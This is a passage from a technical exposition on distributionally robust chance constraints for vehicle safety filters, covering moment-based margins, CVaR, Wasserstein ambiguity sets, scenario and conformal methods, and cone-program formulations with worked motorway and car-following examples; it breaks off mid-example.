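$$a^{\top}\mu + \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\,\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma a}\ \le\ b .$$

So far we have shown only that this condition is sufficient. Cantelli's inequality is exact for a two-point distribution of the weighted sum, but that distribution might not be compatible with the whole covariance matrix. If it isn't, the margin is larger than necessary.

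*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, settles this with a construction that it credits to Popescu. Let $L$ be a random number with any distribution that has mean $a^{\top}\mu$ and variance $a^{\top}\Sigma a$, and let $M$ be an independent random vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, such as a Gaussian one. Then form

$$\xi = \frac{\Sigma a}{a^{\top}\Sigma a}\,L + \Big(I - \frac{\Sigma a\,a^{\top}}{a^{\top}\Sigma a}\Big)M .$$

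Multiplying by $a^{\top}$ cancels the second term and leaves $a^{\top}\xi = L$. A short calculation confirms that $\xi$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The first term accounts for how the components of $\xi$ vary with $L$, and the second supplies the rest of their variation. Every one-dimensional distribution with mean $a^{\top}\mu$ and variance $a^{\top}\Sigma a$, including the two-point one, is therefore the projection of some vector distribution in the ambiguity set.

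The condition is then necessary as well. If the left side exceeds $b$, there is a two-point distribution that goes slightly beyond $b$ with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. For any risk level between 0 and 1,

$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}(\mu,\Sigma)} P(a^{\top}\xi \le b) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a^{\top}\mu + \kappa(\varepsilon)\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma a} \le b ,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\mu,\Sigma)$ is the set of all distributions with that mean and covariance. Control engineers usually attribute this theorem to Calafiore and El Ghaoui, who published it in 2006. Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, for example, state it as a lemma and refer to them for the proof. The formula itself is a few years older and comes from work on classification and on investment portfolios.

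### The same margin limits the average of the worst cases

A chance constraint limits how often violations occur, but not how large they are. Under a 1% limit, a clearance of 3.9 m instead of the required 4 m counts the same as a crash at full speed. A stricter alternative is to limit the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst $\varepsilon$ share of cases.

When only the mean and covariance are known, value-at-risk and CVaR lead to the same constraint. Value-at-risk is the smallest threshold that a loss stays below with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) explains that minimising this threshold is another way of writing a chance constraint. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves that if a risk measure depends only on the loss's distribution,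 and shifts and scales along with the loss, then its worst case over $\mathcal{P}(\mu,\Sigma)$ is the mean plus a coefficient times the standard deviation. Value-at-risk and CVaR both meet these conditions, so only the coefficient could differ.

For value-at-risk the coefficient is $\kappa(\varepsilon)$. For CVaR it follows from a result that Scarf published in 1958: if a variable has mean 0 and variance 1, its average excess over a level $\beta$ is at most $\tfrac12(\sqrt{\beta^2+1}-\beta)$. CVaR equals the minimum over $\beta$ of $\beta$ plus the average excess divided by $\varepsilon$, so its worst case is at most

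$$\min_{\beta}\ \Big[\beta + \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\big(\sqrt{\beta^2+1}-\beta\big)\Big] = \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} .$$

It can't be lower either, because the average of the worst cases is never below the threshold where they begin. So for every driver whose acceleration has mean −0.08 and standard deviation 0.796, the average braking in the worst 1% of cases is at most 8 m/s². A filter with the robust margin already allows for braking that hard. The Gaussian margin gives no comparable assurance about drivers whose acceleration isn't Gaussian.

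### Letting the covariance choose the line

The half-plane in the constraint replaces the real danger region, which for two parallel cars is a rectangle of relative positions. A generalisation of Cantelli's inequality, the Marshall–Olkin bound, shows how much this costs. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves that, for any closed convex region that does not contain the mean, the highest probability of landing in the region is

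$$\frac{1}{1+\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta^2 = \min_{\xi \in C}\ (\xi-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\xi-\mu) ,$$

where $C$ is the region and $\Delta$ its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The half-plane that touches the region at its nearest point, in this measure, is exactly as far away and so has the same worst-case probability. With the right line, the replacement costs nothing.

Safaoui and Summers's worked example uses the line perpendicular to the one joining the two cars' centres, which is often the wrong choice. Suppose the prediction puts another car 10 m ahead and one lane (3.75 m) to the left. Its position has a standard deviation of 2 m along the road and 0.3 m across it, and the errors in the two directions are uncorrelated. Both cars are 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide, and for simplicity there is no extra clearance.

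With the normal along the direction between the centres, the room is 5.5 m, or 2.9 times the standard deviation of 1.9 m in that direction, which gives a worst-case collision probability of 10.4%. A normal pointing straight across the road reduces the room to 1.85 m, but it also reduces the standard deviation to 0.3 m, so the probability falls to 2.6%. The best normal is within 4° of that one and gives 2.2%. The car's predicted motion and its uncertainty are the same in all three calculations, but a filter with a risk level of 5% would intervene if it used the first normal and leave the action unchanged if it used either of the others.

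Finding the nearest point is a small convex problem for each vehicle, and the filter can solve it at the nominal action before computing a correction. A large correction would move the ego car and change the best line, so the filter may have to solve the problem again.

### Quadratic program or cone program

The square root in the theorem is the length of a vector, since $\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma a} = \lVert \Sigma^{1/2}a \rVert$, which is why researchers call the constraint a second-order cone constraint. The filter has to solve a cone program only if this vector depends on the action, which it doesn't in the simplest driving filters.

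Start from the half-plane constraint $n^{\top}Bu \ge d(n) - n^{\top}c + n^{\top}p_o$, and let only the other vehicle's position $p_o$ be random, with mean $\bar p_o$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The theorem turns it into

$$n^{\top}Bu\ \ge\ d(n) - n^{\top}c + n^{\top}\bar p_o + \kappa(\varepsilon)\,\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}n \rVert .$$

The last term contains no $u$. The filter can compute it before the optimisation starts, and what remains is a linear inequality. With one such row for each constraint, the projection becomes a quadratic program:

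$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Gu \le g .$$

Each row of $G$ is $-n^{\top}B$ for one constraint, and the matching entry of $g$ already includes the safety margin.

Renganathan, Shames and Summers (2020), in *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints*, use a constraint of this type to plan a robot's path among obstacles. They add the covariance of the robot's position to that of the obstacle's, so one margin covers both localisation error and prediction error. (The inequality in the probability statement printed before the constraint is reversed, but the constraint itself is correct.) In simulation, they grew three trees of possible paths through a cluttered space, one with no margin, one with the Gaussian margin and one with the robust margin, the last two at a risk level of 5%. The robust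 planner rejected some narrow passages near the goal as too risky, and its computational complexity was the same as the Gaussian planner's. The obstacles stood still at known positions, and the comparison consists of plotted paths without collision rates. It confirms that the robust margin takes little computation and is more cautious, but doesn't show whether the caution was worthwhile.

*Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2023) uses the same structure with a learned policy, placing a chance-constrained filter after an RL policy trained for a single drone. The filter separates the drones with planes whose directions the designer specifies, and a commercial solver solves the quadratic program. Computing time rose only modestly as the number of drones increased.

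A true cone constraint appears when something uncertain multiplies the action. The weights in the theorem then depend on the action, $a(u) = Fu + f$, and the filter solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u,\,t}\quad & t\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert \le t,\\
& \kappa(\varepsilon)\,\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}(Fu+f) \rVert\ \le\ b - \mu^{\top}(Fu+f) .
\end{aligned}$$

This is a second-order cone program (SOCP). The first constraint represents the distance to the nominal action with a separate cone, so the objective is linear. The second is the chance constraint, with the action on both sides of the inequality.

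#### Uncertain brakes

An uncertain brake gain is the simplest example. If the driver's computer requests an acceleration $a$, the car delivers $ga$, where $g$ has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma_g$ because of wet discs, load or slope. In the motorway example the requirement becomes $ga - a_o \le 2$. If $g$ is uncorrelated with the lead car's acceleration, which has the moments of the rare braker, the constraint at 1% is

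$$9.95\,\sqrt{0.796^2 + \sigma_g^2a^2}\ \le\ 1.92 - a .$$

Requesting harder braking makes the right side larger, but it also increases the uncertainty about how hard the car will brake. If the gain is known exactly, the ego car must brake at 6 m/s², as before. If the gain has a standard deviation of 5%, the car must request 6.7 m/s². At 10% it must request 14.8 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver, and at 11% no request satisfies the constraint.

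This result is mathematically correct but poor engineering, because the ambiguity set includes brakes that sometimes speed the car up. A mean gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.11 allow the gain to be slightly negative in 1% of cases. Real brakes don't do that, but the theorem uses only the mean and variance. An engineer can add bounds on the gain to the ambiguity set, which makes the constraint more complicated, or use a fixed worst-case gain for the brakes and model only the other driver probabilistically.

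#### Other ways for the action to enter the norm

An obstacle with an uncertain heading has the same effect. If the heading of an 18 m lorry is off by 5°, the end it pivots about stays in place, but the far end of its side is off by 1.6 m. The margin the ego car needs therefore depends on where along the lorry the car will be, and so on the car's action. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) models this by making the direction and offset of each obstacle face random. The planned position multiplies the random direction, so the position appears inside the norm. The paper uses the Gaussian factor and binary variables that select which face the vehicle stays beyond.

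The chance constraint also becomes a second-order cone constraint when later actions follow rules that react to the other vehicles. *Stochastic MPC with Dual Control for Autonomous Driving with Multi-Modal Interaction-Aware Predictions* (Nair, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2022) uses rules that each add a multiple of the disturbances the car will have observed by then, and the optimiser chooses the multiples. These multiples appear inside the norm because they scale random quantities.

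In a simplified version of the motorway example, the lead car holds an acceleration $a_o$ for two seconds, so the uncertain part of the gap is $2a_o$ and the robust margin is 15.8 m. If the ego car observes $a_o$ during the first second and adds $Ma_o$ to its own acceleration during the second, it travels an extra $\tfrac12 Ma_o$, and the uncertain part becomes $(2 - M/2)\,a_o$. With $M = 1$, the margin falls to 11.9 m. But the ego car's future braking is now random too, so its braking limit needs its own chance constraint.

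In Nakka and colleagues' work, the uncertainty comes from a robot's dynamics, which are partly learned from data. They write the random state as a sum of fixed polynomials in a standard Gaussian variable, with coefficients that the planner chooses. The mean of the state is linear in those coefficients, and its standard deviation is the length of a vector that is also linear in them, so the theorem again gives a second-order cone constraint. Because the learned dynamics are nonlinear, the planner linearises them around its last trajectory, solves the convex problem and repeats. In tests on a simulated planar spacecraft robot, these plans were safe more often than plans that ignored the uncertainty.

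### What convexity requires

The length of a vector is a convex function of that vector. The set of permitted actions is therefore convex when the length is multiplied by a positive factor and placed on the smaller side of the inequality. With a negative factor, the constraint would loosen as uncertainty grew, and the permitted actions could fall into two separate ranges with forbidden actions between them.

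The Gaussian version of the theorem replaces $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ with $\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$, the level that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability $1-\varepsilon$. This factor is 2.33 at 1% risk, zero at 50% and negative above that. *Distributionally robust joint chance constraints* therefore limits the cone reformulation to $\varepsilon \le 0.5$. The moment version has no such limit because its factor, $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, is positive for every risk level between 0 and 1. Even at 50%, it requires a margin of one standard deviation, because a distribution split equally between $-\sigma$ and $+\sigma$ falls on the unsafe side half the time.

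The Gaussian version's restriction to violation probabilities of at most one half has no practical effect on a collision filter, because nobody would accept a higher probability of collision. The restriction doesn't matter at all for a quadratic program, since a linear inequality is convex whatever the constant on its right side.

A more serious condition is that the weights must be linear in the action and the covariance $\Sigma$ must not depend on the action. A prediction network might predict a larger variance for the other driver when the ego car plans to cut in closely. If the filter feeds each candidate action back into that network, the margin becomes an arbitrary function of the action and the problem is no longer convex. The usual remedy is to evaluate the covariance once, at the nominal action, and hold it fixed during the optimisation, which changes little when the correction is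 small.

### Wrong moments and several constraints

The theorem covers all distributions with the stated mean and covariance, and no others. If the lead car's true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the worst-case probability of violation rises from 1% to 3.9%. Errors in the mean can also break the guarantee. In a Gaussian example from Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, the standard deviation is known but the mean is estimated by averaging recorded samples. The computed solution breaks the original constraint half the time, however many samples there are, because the average falls on the unsafe side of the true mean half the time. With more samples it breaks the constraint by less, so the practical harm fades, but the exact guarantee requires an additional margin for estimation error.

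The theorem also covers only one inequality at a time, whereas a car has to avoid several vehicles over several time steps. The standard solution is to divide the permitted risk among the constraints. This keeps the total risk within the limit, because the probability that at least one constraint fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, but it can be more cautious than necessary.

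Pinelis gives an exact answer for one small case, where a single random number must stay between two limits. This case describes a car merging between two others when only its own position is uncertain. Splitting a 1% risk equally between front and back requires 14.1 standard deviations of room on each side, while the exact bound requires 10. If one side has at least 10.2, the other needs only 9.95, the same as if there were no car on the side with more room.

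## Using recorded samples instead of a mean and covariance

Reducing a thousand recorded prediction errors to a mean and a covariance discards most of the information in them. Collecting more data then helps only a little. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) point out in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* that moment-based constraints stay conservative however many samples there are, because even perfectly known moments leave every distribution with those moments in the ambiguity set. An ambiguity set built around the samples themselves can shrink as data accumulate.

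### A ball around the recordings

Suppose the prediction module assumes that the lead car will hold its speed. The prediction error is then the car's actual acceleration $a_o$ over the next two seconds. Given $N$ recorded values of $a_o$, the *empirical distribution* gives each one probability $1/N$.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where moving a probability $p$ over a distance $x$ takes $px$ of work. The Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a distance $\theta$ of the empirical one. The radius $\theta$ has the same unit as the data, here m/s². A radius of 0.05 m/s² allows every recording to move by 0.05 m/s², or 5% of the probability to move by 1 m/s², or 1% of it by 5 m/s². The ball therefore includes traffic in which every driver brakes imperceptibly harder and traffic in which one driver in a hundred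 brakes much harder.

The ball also contains distributions that give some probability to events nobody recorded. This is an advantage over sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of how much two distributions differ. As Chen and colleagues explain, every distribution in such a set gives zero probability to anything that has zero probability under the reference distribution. If no driver in the recordings made an emergency stop, no distribution in that set includes one.

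When the errors have several components, the designer has to scale them first. Without scaling, one radian counts the same as one metre, so a heading error of 5° counts as 9 cm, even though it moves the end of a long lorry much further.

### From the chance constraint to CVaR

As before, write the collision constraint as $a^{\top}\xi \le b$, where $\xi$ is the random vector and $a$ contains its weights. Most filters of this kind do not impose the chance constraint itself. They limit the CVaR, the average of the worst cases, instead:

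$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(L) = \min_{\beta}\Big[\beta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\,(L-\beta)^{+}\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss, here $a^{\top}\xi$, and $(x)^{+}$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. For $N$ samples, this is the average of the $\varepsilon N$ largest losses.

A CVaR constraint implies the chance constraint. If the average loss over the worst 1% of cases is at most $b$, then the smallest loss among them is also at most $b$, so the loss exceeds $b$ at most 1% of the time.

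The filter needs the largest CVaR over the whole ball. Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, derive it by duality for a broad class of constraints, but for a linear one a shorter argument is enough. Moving a sample by a distance $x$ changes $a^{\top}\xi$ by at most $\lVert a\rVert x$. A total budget of $\theta$ can therefore raise the average excess $\mathbb{E}(L-\beta)^{+}$ by at most $\theta\lVert a\rVert$, and the CVaR by at most $\theta\lVert a\rVert/\varepsilon$. One distribution in the ball reaches this limit. Take the worst $\varepsilon$ share of the samples and move each by $\theta/\varepsilon$ in the direction of $a$. This uses exactly the budget, and the average of the worst cases rises by $\theta\lVert a\rVert/\varepsilon$. The constraint is therefore

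$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}^{\text{samples}}(a^{\top}\xi) + \frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\lVert a\rVert \ \le\ b .$$

As with the moment-based margin, this is a linear inequality in the action when the weights are fixed. When they depend on the action, the term $\lVert a(u)\rVert$ makes it a second-order cone constraint, and the CVaR needs one extra variable $s_i$ for each sample:

$$\beta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i + \frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\lVert a(u)\rVert \le b(u), \qquad s_i \ge a(u)^{\top}\xi_i - \beta, \qquad s_i \ge 0 .$$

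A thousand samples add a thousand variables, whereas the moment-based cone constraint has the same size for any number of recordings.

### The price of the radius and the price of CVaR

Because the radius is divided by $\varepsilon$, even a small radius can add a large margin. In the motorway example, $\lVert a\rVert$ is 1, so a radius of 0.05 m/s² adds 1 m/s² of margin at a risk level of 5% and 5 m/s² at 1%.

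CVaR adds some caution of its own. Chen and colleagues prove that the exact chance constraint over the ball holds when moving an $\varepsilon$ share of the samples into the unsafe region would cost at least $\theta$. For a linear constraint, this condition is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{worst } \varepsilon N}\big(b - a^{\top}\xi_i\big)^{+} \ \ge\ \theta\lVert a\rVert .$$

Multiplying the CVaR constraint by $\varepsilon$ and rearranging gives the same inequality without the superscript plus. The two conditions differ only when some samples are already unsafe. The exact condition counts an unsafe sample as zero, however far beyond the limit it lies, while the CVaR condition counts it as a negative value that the other samples have to offset.

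Suppose the driver from the previous section brakes at 8 m/s² in 10 of 1,000 recordings and holds a constant speed in the other 990. Let the radius be 0.05 m/s².

| Hardest braking that the filter allows for | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Known mean and standard deviation | 3.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Wasserstein ball, CVaR | 2.6 m/s² | 13 m/s² |
| Wasserstein ball, exact chance constraint | 1.25 m/s² | 13 m/s² |

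At 5%, the exact constraint allows violations in all ten emergency stops, since they use up only a fifth of the permitted risk. CVaR accounts for their severity and requires twice the margin. Some of this extra caution is useful in a collision filter, but Chen and colleagues show that CVaR-based solutions can be much worse than the exact optimum.

For a single constraint with fixed weights, the exact version is no harder to use. Its left side grows with $b$, so the filter can find the smallest admissible $b$ by a one-dimensional search. When the weights depend on the action, the exact version needs a binary variable for every sample, which makes it poorly suited to a filter that runs ten times a second.

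The previous section showed that a CVaR constraint is no more conservative than the chance constraint when the mean and covariance are known exactly. Hota and colleagues note that the same holds over a Wasserstein ball when $N\varepsilon \le 1$ and the errors have no known bounds. With 60 recordings and a risk level of 1%, each recording has a probability of 1.7%, so the worst 1% of cases falls within a single recording and the CVaR equals the worst sample. At this risk level, the second-worst recording affects the CVaR only when there are more than 100 recordings.

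The table also shows that, at 1%, the ball includes distributions in which the lead car brakes at 13 m/s², which ordinary tyres cannot do. Hota and colleagues give a version of the constraint for errors within known linear bounds. With a bound of 8 m/s² on the lead car's braking, the margin in the last column falls to 8 m/s².

More recordings allow a smaller radius. For one uncertain number, the typical distance between the empirical and the true distribution falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a radius one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many recordings. With three or more uncertain numbers, the distance falls more slowly.

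### An early test in cruise control

Long, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Stable Control Synthesis for Uncertain System Models*, put this constraint into a control barrier function. Their simulated car has a target speed of 35 m/s and follows another that holds 20 m/s. The safety function is the gap minus both 1.8 seconds of headway and a braking term. Three random weights set the size of the model's errors in air drag, in the force the car delivers and in how the gap changes. The force error multiplies the action, so the filter solves a second-order cone program.

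They compared four controllers, one of them in two versions, in eight cases with 50 simulations each. The sample-based controllers had only ten samples of the weights. In two cases, the samples and the true errors had the same Gaussian distribution. In five others the distribution changed, and in the remaining case the stated bounds on the errors were also wrong. The table gives the share of simulations that entered an unsafe state.

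| Controller | What it assumes about the errors | Same distribution | Changed distribution | Wrong bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain barrier filter | There are none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian chance constraint | Gaussian, fitted to samples | 0% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Worst-case robust | Within stated bounds | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Wasserstein, bounded | Near the samples and within stated bounds | 0% | 0% | 98% |
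| Wasserstein, unbounded | Near the samples | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row do not confirm the guarantee, which covers only distributions within $\theta$ of the samples. In four of the five cases with a changed distribution, the samples averaged about 1.9 and the true weights averaged −1, so the true distribution was at least 2.9 away, well outside the radius of 0.3 or 0.5. The controller probably stayed safe because its margin depends on $\theta/\varepsilon$. With ten samples and risk levels of 10% and 5%, the CVaR equaled the worst sample in every case, and the constraint moved that sample a further 3 to 10 units in the harmful direction.

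The extra distance the car kept beyond the required minimum fits this explanation. In those four cases, $\theta/\varepsilon$ was 3, 5, 6 and 10, and the unbounded distributionally robust controller kept an average of 0.56, 1.42, 1.94 and 4.49 m extra. The worst-case controller, which guards against everything within the bounds, kept about 1 m, so the unbounded controller kept over four times as much at the strictest setting. The bounded version kept only 0.5 to 0.6 m and was just as safe, as long as its bounds were right.

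This was an early result, with a lead car that never brakes and no learned policy. Later work changed both the barrier condition and the ambiguity set. Long and colleagues limit the CVaR of the barrier condition, which describes how fast the safety margin may shrink at the current instant. Chriat and Sun (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, call this a relaxed criterion and reverse the order. They first compute the worst-case CVaR of the safety function, then limit how fast it may worsen. This protects the quantity the designer cares about, but the filter has to differentiate through an optimisation problem. They offer an approximate version of the method for systems such as cars, which need a higher-order barrier.

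*Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to merge an automated vehicle's sensor estimates of an obstacle's position into a barycentre, the distribution closest to all the estimates on average. It then draws the samples for the barrier condition from this barycentre. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses no ball and needs only the quantiles of the disturbance, which can be estimated from data.

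A fixed ball also doesn't account for how other drivers react to the ego car. *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (Rahaman, Kumari and Hota, 2025) replaces the Wasserstein distance with a kernel-based one and lets the centre of the set depend on the ego car's plan, so that recordings from similar situations count for more. It sets the radius by resampling the data. In the paper's simulations, this method avoided collisions more often than methods without the context or without the robustness. However, it requires solving a nonlinear optimisation problem, and the training data came from simulated drivers who follow a simple avoidance rule.

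### The scenario approach

A simpler way to use samples is to require the constraint to hold for every sample. On the motorway, the filter then allows for the hardest braking on record. This *scenario approach* has no radius, and its guarantee depends on the number of recordings, $N$. The hardest recorded braking is too low for a 1% risk level only if none of the $N$ independent recordings falls in the hardest-braking 1% of cases, which happens with probability $0.99^N$. With 299 recordings this probability is below 5%, so the filter meets the risk limit with 95% confidence. For convex problems with two decision variables, such as acceleration and steering, a standard result by Campi and Garatti raises the required number of recordings to 473.

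Adding recordings can only make such a filter more cautious, because the maximum over the samples never decreases as more are added. The usual remedy is to discard a few of the most limiting samples and adjust the probability calculation to account for their removal.

Samples can also come from a prediction model instead of recordings. In *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023) use a model in which each sample contains the future paths of all nearby road users. The planner finds a trajectory that stays clear in every sample. This limits the probability of any collision during the whole plan without dividing the risk among vehicles and time steps. The method was tested on a robot and a self-driving car in simulations with pedestrians. Both reached their goals faster than with planners that treat each step separately,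 and computing times were in the tens of milliseconds. The model can produce as many samples as the planner needs, so the number is limited only by computing time. But de Groot and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee refers to the model's distribution. If the model never predicts that a pedestrian turns back, drawing more samples will not add that case.

The scenario approach can tolerate a changed distribution if the designer lowers the risk level in advance. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, compare several ways to measure the change. If no event becomes more than $M$ times as likely as it was under the sampled distribution, designing for a risk level of $\varepsilon/M$ keeps the risk under the new distribution within $\varepsilon$. They tested this on 25 Gaussian distributions with means between −1 and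 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. To cover all of them at 1%, this measure required a level of 0.49%, which for one uncertain number raises the sample count from 299 to about 610. A second measure required 0.03%, or about 10,000 samples. The other three, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence, gave a level of zero, which no number of samples can reach. Even the best measure fails if the new traffic contains something that was impossible in the old, because no finite $M$ then exists.

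### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* ranks the $N$ recorded values and takes one of the highest as its bound. If a new value comes from the same distribution, whatever its shape, and is independent of the recordings, it is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ ranks among them. With 99 recordings, it therefore has a 1% chance of exceeding the highest.

This 1% is an average over all the sets of recordings that a developer might have collected. A car uses one set for its whole life, and an unlucky set gives too low a bound every time. To protect against this, Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, take a higher rank. If the permitted miss rate at each step is $\delta$, they raise the quantile from $1-\delta$ to

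$$1-\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}} ,$$

and the bound then meets the limit with confidence $1-\beta$. The correction must be smaller than $\delta$, so a miss rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 recordings. The scenario approach gives the same assurance with 299. For a single uncertain number, both methods pick a value from the ranked recordings, and the difference comes from the general inequality behind the correction, which is wasteful at low risk. Lee and colleagues name tighter rules as future work.

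Their filter sits behind a simple speed controller and computes the bound on the lead car's braking once, offline, from 10,000 samples. At each step it only has to enforce an upper limit on acceleration. They allowed a 20% probability of leaving the safe set within ten steps and required 85% confidence. In 10,000 simulated drives, each with new recordings, the filter met the 20% limit in 99.97% of them, compared with 52.23% without the correction. The correction raised the average bound from 1.56 to 2.10 m/s². A worst-case filter would have had to allow for 8 m/s².

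The test was much easier than real traffic. Ten steps lasted only a tenth of a second, and the lead car's acceleration changed at random every hundredth of a second, independently of its previous value. Such accelerations almost cancel out, typically changing the car's speed by 0.07 m/s over one second, whereas a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² for that second slows by 8 m/s. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover accelerations that depend on each other over time or a change in the distribution. Their method also requires the uncertain term to be separate from the action, so it can't handle uncertainty in the brakes.

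*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies an adaptive variant to learned filters. The variant raises the bound after a miss and lowers it otherwise. This controls how often the bound fails in the long run, even when the distribution drifts, but the car has to experience the misses first.

### Choosing a method

| | Guarantee | Samples at ε = 1%, one uncertain number | After a change in the distribution |
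|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein ball with CVaR | Covers every distribution within θ | Any number, but θ must cover the sampling error | Holds up to a distance θ |
| Scenario approach | 95% confidence for this set of samples | 299 | Holds only with a lowered risk level |
| Conformal, uncorrected | Average over sets of samples | 99 | Lost |
| Conformal, corrected | 95% confidence for this set of samples | About 15,000 | Lost |

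All the counts in the table assume independent samples, so a developer should first count the independent events in the recordings. At ten frames a second, 25 minutes of driving produce 15,000 frames, but a single braking manoeuvre fills dozens of them. With fewer than about 100 independent events and a risk level of 1%, the samples contain almost no information about the tail. A mean and covariance, or a physical limit on braking, is then a better basis for the margin.

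If several hundred independent recordings are available from the traffic in which the car will drive, a ranked value is the simplest choice, because the filter can store it as one number and nobody has to choose a radius. If a prediction model already produces whole trajectories for many road users, the scenario approach makes the best use of them, provided that someone checks the model against real traffic.

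The Wasserstein ball is worth using when the developer expects the traffic to change and can estimate roughly by how much. Before adopting it, they should compute $\theta/\varepsilon$ and compare it with the accelerations a car can physically reach. If the ratio is 5 m/s², they need reliable bounds on the errors, a higher risk level or much more data.

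## Computing the corrected action, and what to do when none exists

Whichever ambiguity set the designer chooses, the result is a list of inequalities in acceleration and steering. The filter then has about a tenth of a second to find the action that satisfies all of them and is closest to the policy's proposal. Sometimes no action satisfies them all, so the designer has to decide in advance what the car does in that case.

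### One pass through the filter

At every control step the filter goes through the same routine.

1. Read the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$ and the car's own position and speed.
2. Update the predicted mean and covariance, or the samples, for each nearby vehicle.
3. Build the constraints. For each vehicle and each future moment, choose the separating line, compute the safety margin and write down the inequality. Add the limits of the brakes, engine and steering.
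4. Substitute the nominal action into every constraint. If it satisfies them all, keep it and skip step 5.
5. Otherwise, find the admissible action with the smallest weighted distance to the nominal one. If there is none, or the solver has not finished in time, use the fallback manoeuvre.
6. Send the action to the actuators.
7. Log the nominal action, the action sent, the constraint that forced the change, the solver's status and the predictions used.

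Step 4 takes a few multiplications, so the optimiser runs only when an intervention is necessary. The problem in step 5 is

$$\min_{u}\ (u-u_{\text{nom}})^{\top}W\,(u-u_{\text{nom}}) \quad\text{subject to the constraints,}$$

where the matrix $W$ contains one weight for acceleration and one for steering. The weights are necessary because the two have different units. If the nominal action breaks a single linear constraint $g^{\top}u \le \gamma$, and the correction breaks no other, the answer needs no solver:

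$$u = u_{\text{nom}} - \frac{g^{\top}u_{\text{nom}}-\gamma}{g^{\top}W^{-1}g}\;W^{-1}g .$$

Suppose braking 1 m/s² harder and steering 1° further create the same amount of room. With equal weights, the filter makes half of the correction with the brakes and half with the steering. If the designer weights steering four times as heavily, the filter makes 80% of the correction with the brakes.

The corrected action should also change smoothly as the traffic changes, because sudden jumps would switch the brakes on and off. Mestres, Long and colleagues (2023) prove in *Feasibility Analysis and Regularity Characterization of Distributionally Robust Safe Stabilizing Controllers* that the filter with a Wasserstein ball has this property at any state where some action satisfies every constraint with some margin. The proof does not cover states where the last admissible action is about to disappear.

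### A car-following case

The ego car drives at 25 m/s, 24 m behind a car driving at 22 m/s. The designer requires a gap of at least 10 m after two seconds. If the ego car holds acceleration $u$ and the lead car holds $a_o$, the gap after two seconds is

$$24 - 2\cdot 3 + 2a_o - 2u \ \ge\ 10, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u \le 4 + a_o .$$

The lead car's acceleration has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s², and nothing else is known about its distribution. The chance constraint therefore becomes

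$$u \le 4 - \kappa(\varepsilon) .$$

At a risk level of 10%, the tightening factor is $\sqrt{0.9/0.1} = 3$, so the limit is +1.0 m/s². The policy outputs +1.5 m/s², which exceeds the limit, so the filter sends +1.0 m/s² instead.

The constraint allows a 10% risk that the gap falls below 10 m. A 10% risk of collision would be unacceptable, but a collision within the two seconds would require the lead car to brake at 8 m/s², which is eight standard deviations from the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of that is at most 1.5%.

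Now let the car's gain be uncertain too, as in the earlier brake example, with mean 1, standard deviation 0.3 and no correlation with the lead car's behaviour. This gives a true cone constraint:

$$u + 3\sqrt{1 + 0.09\,u^2}\ \le\ 4 .$$

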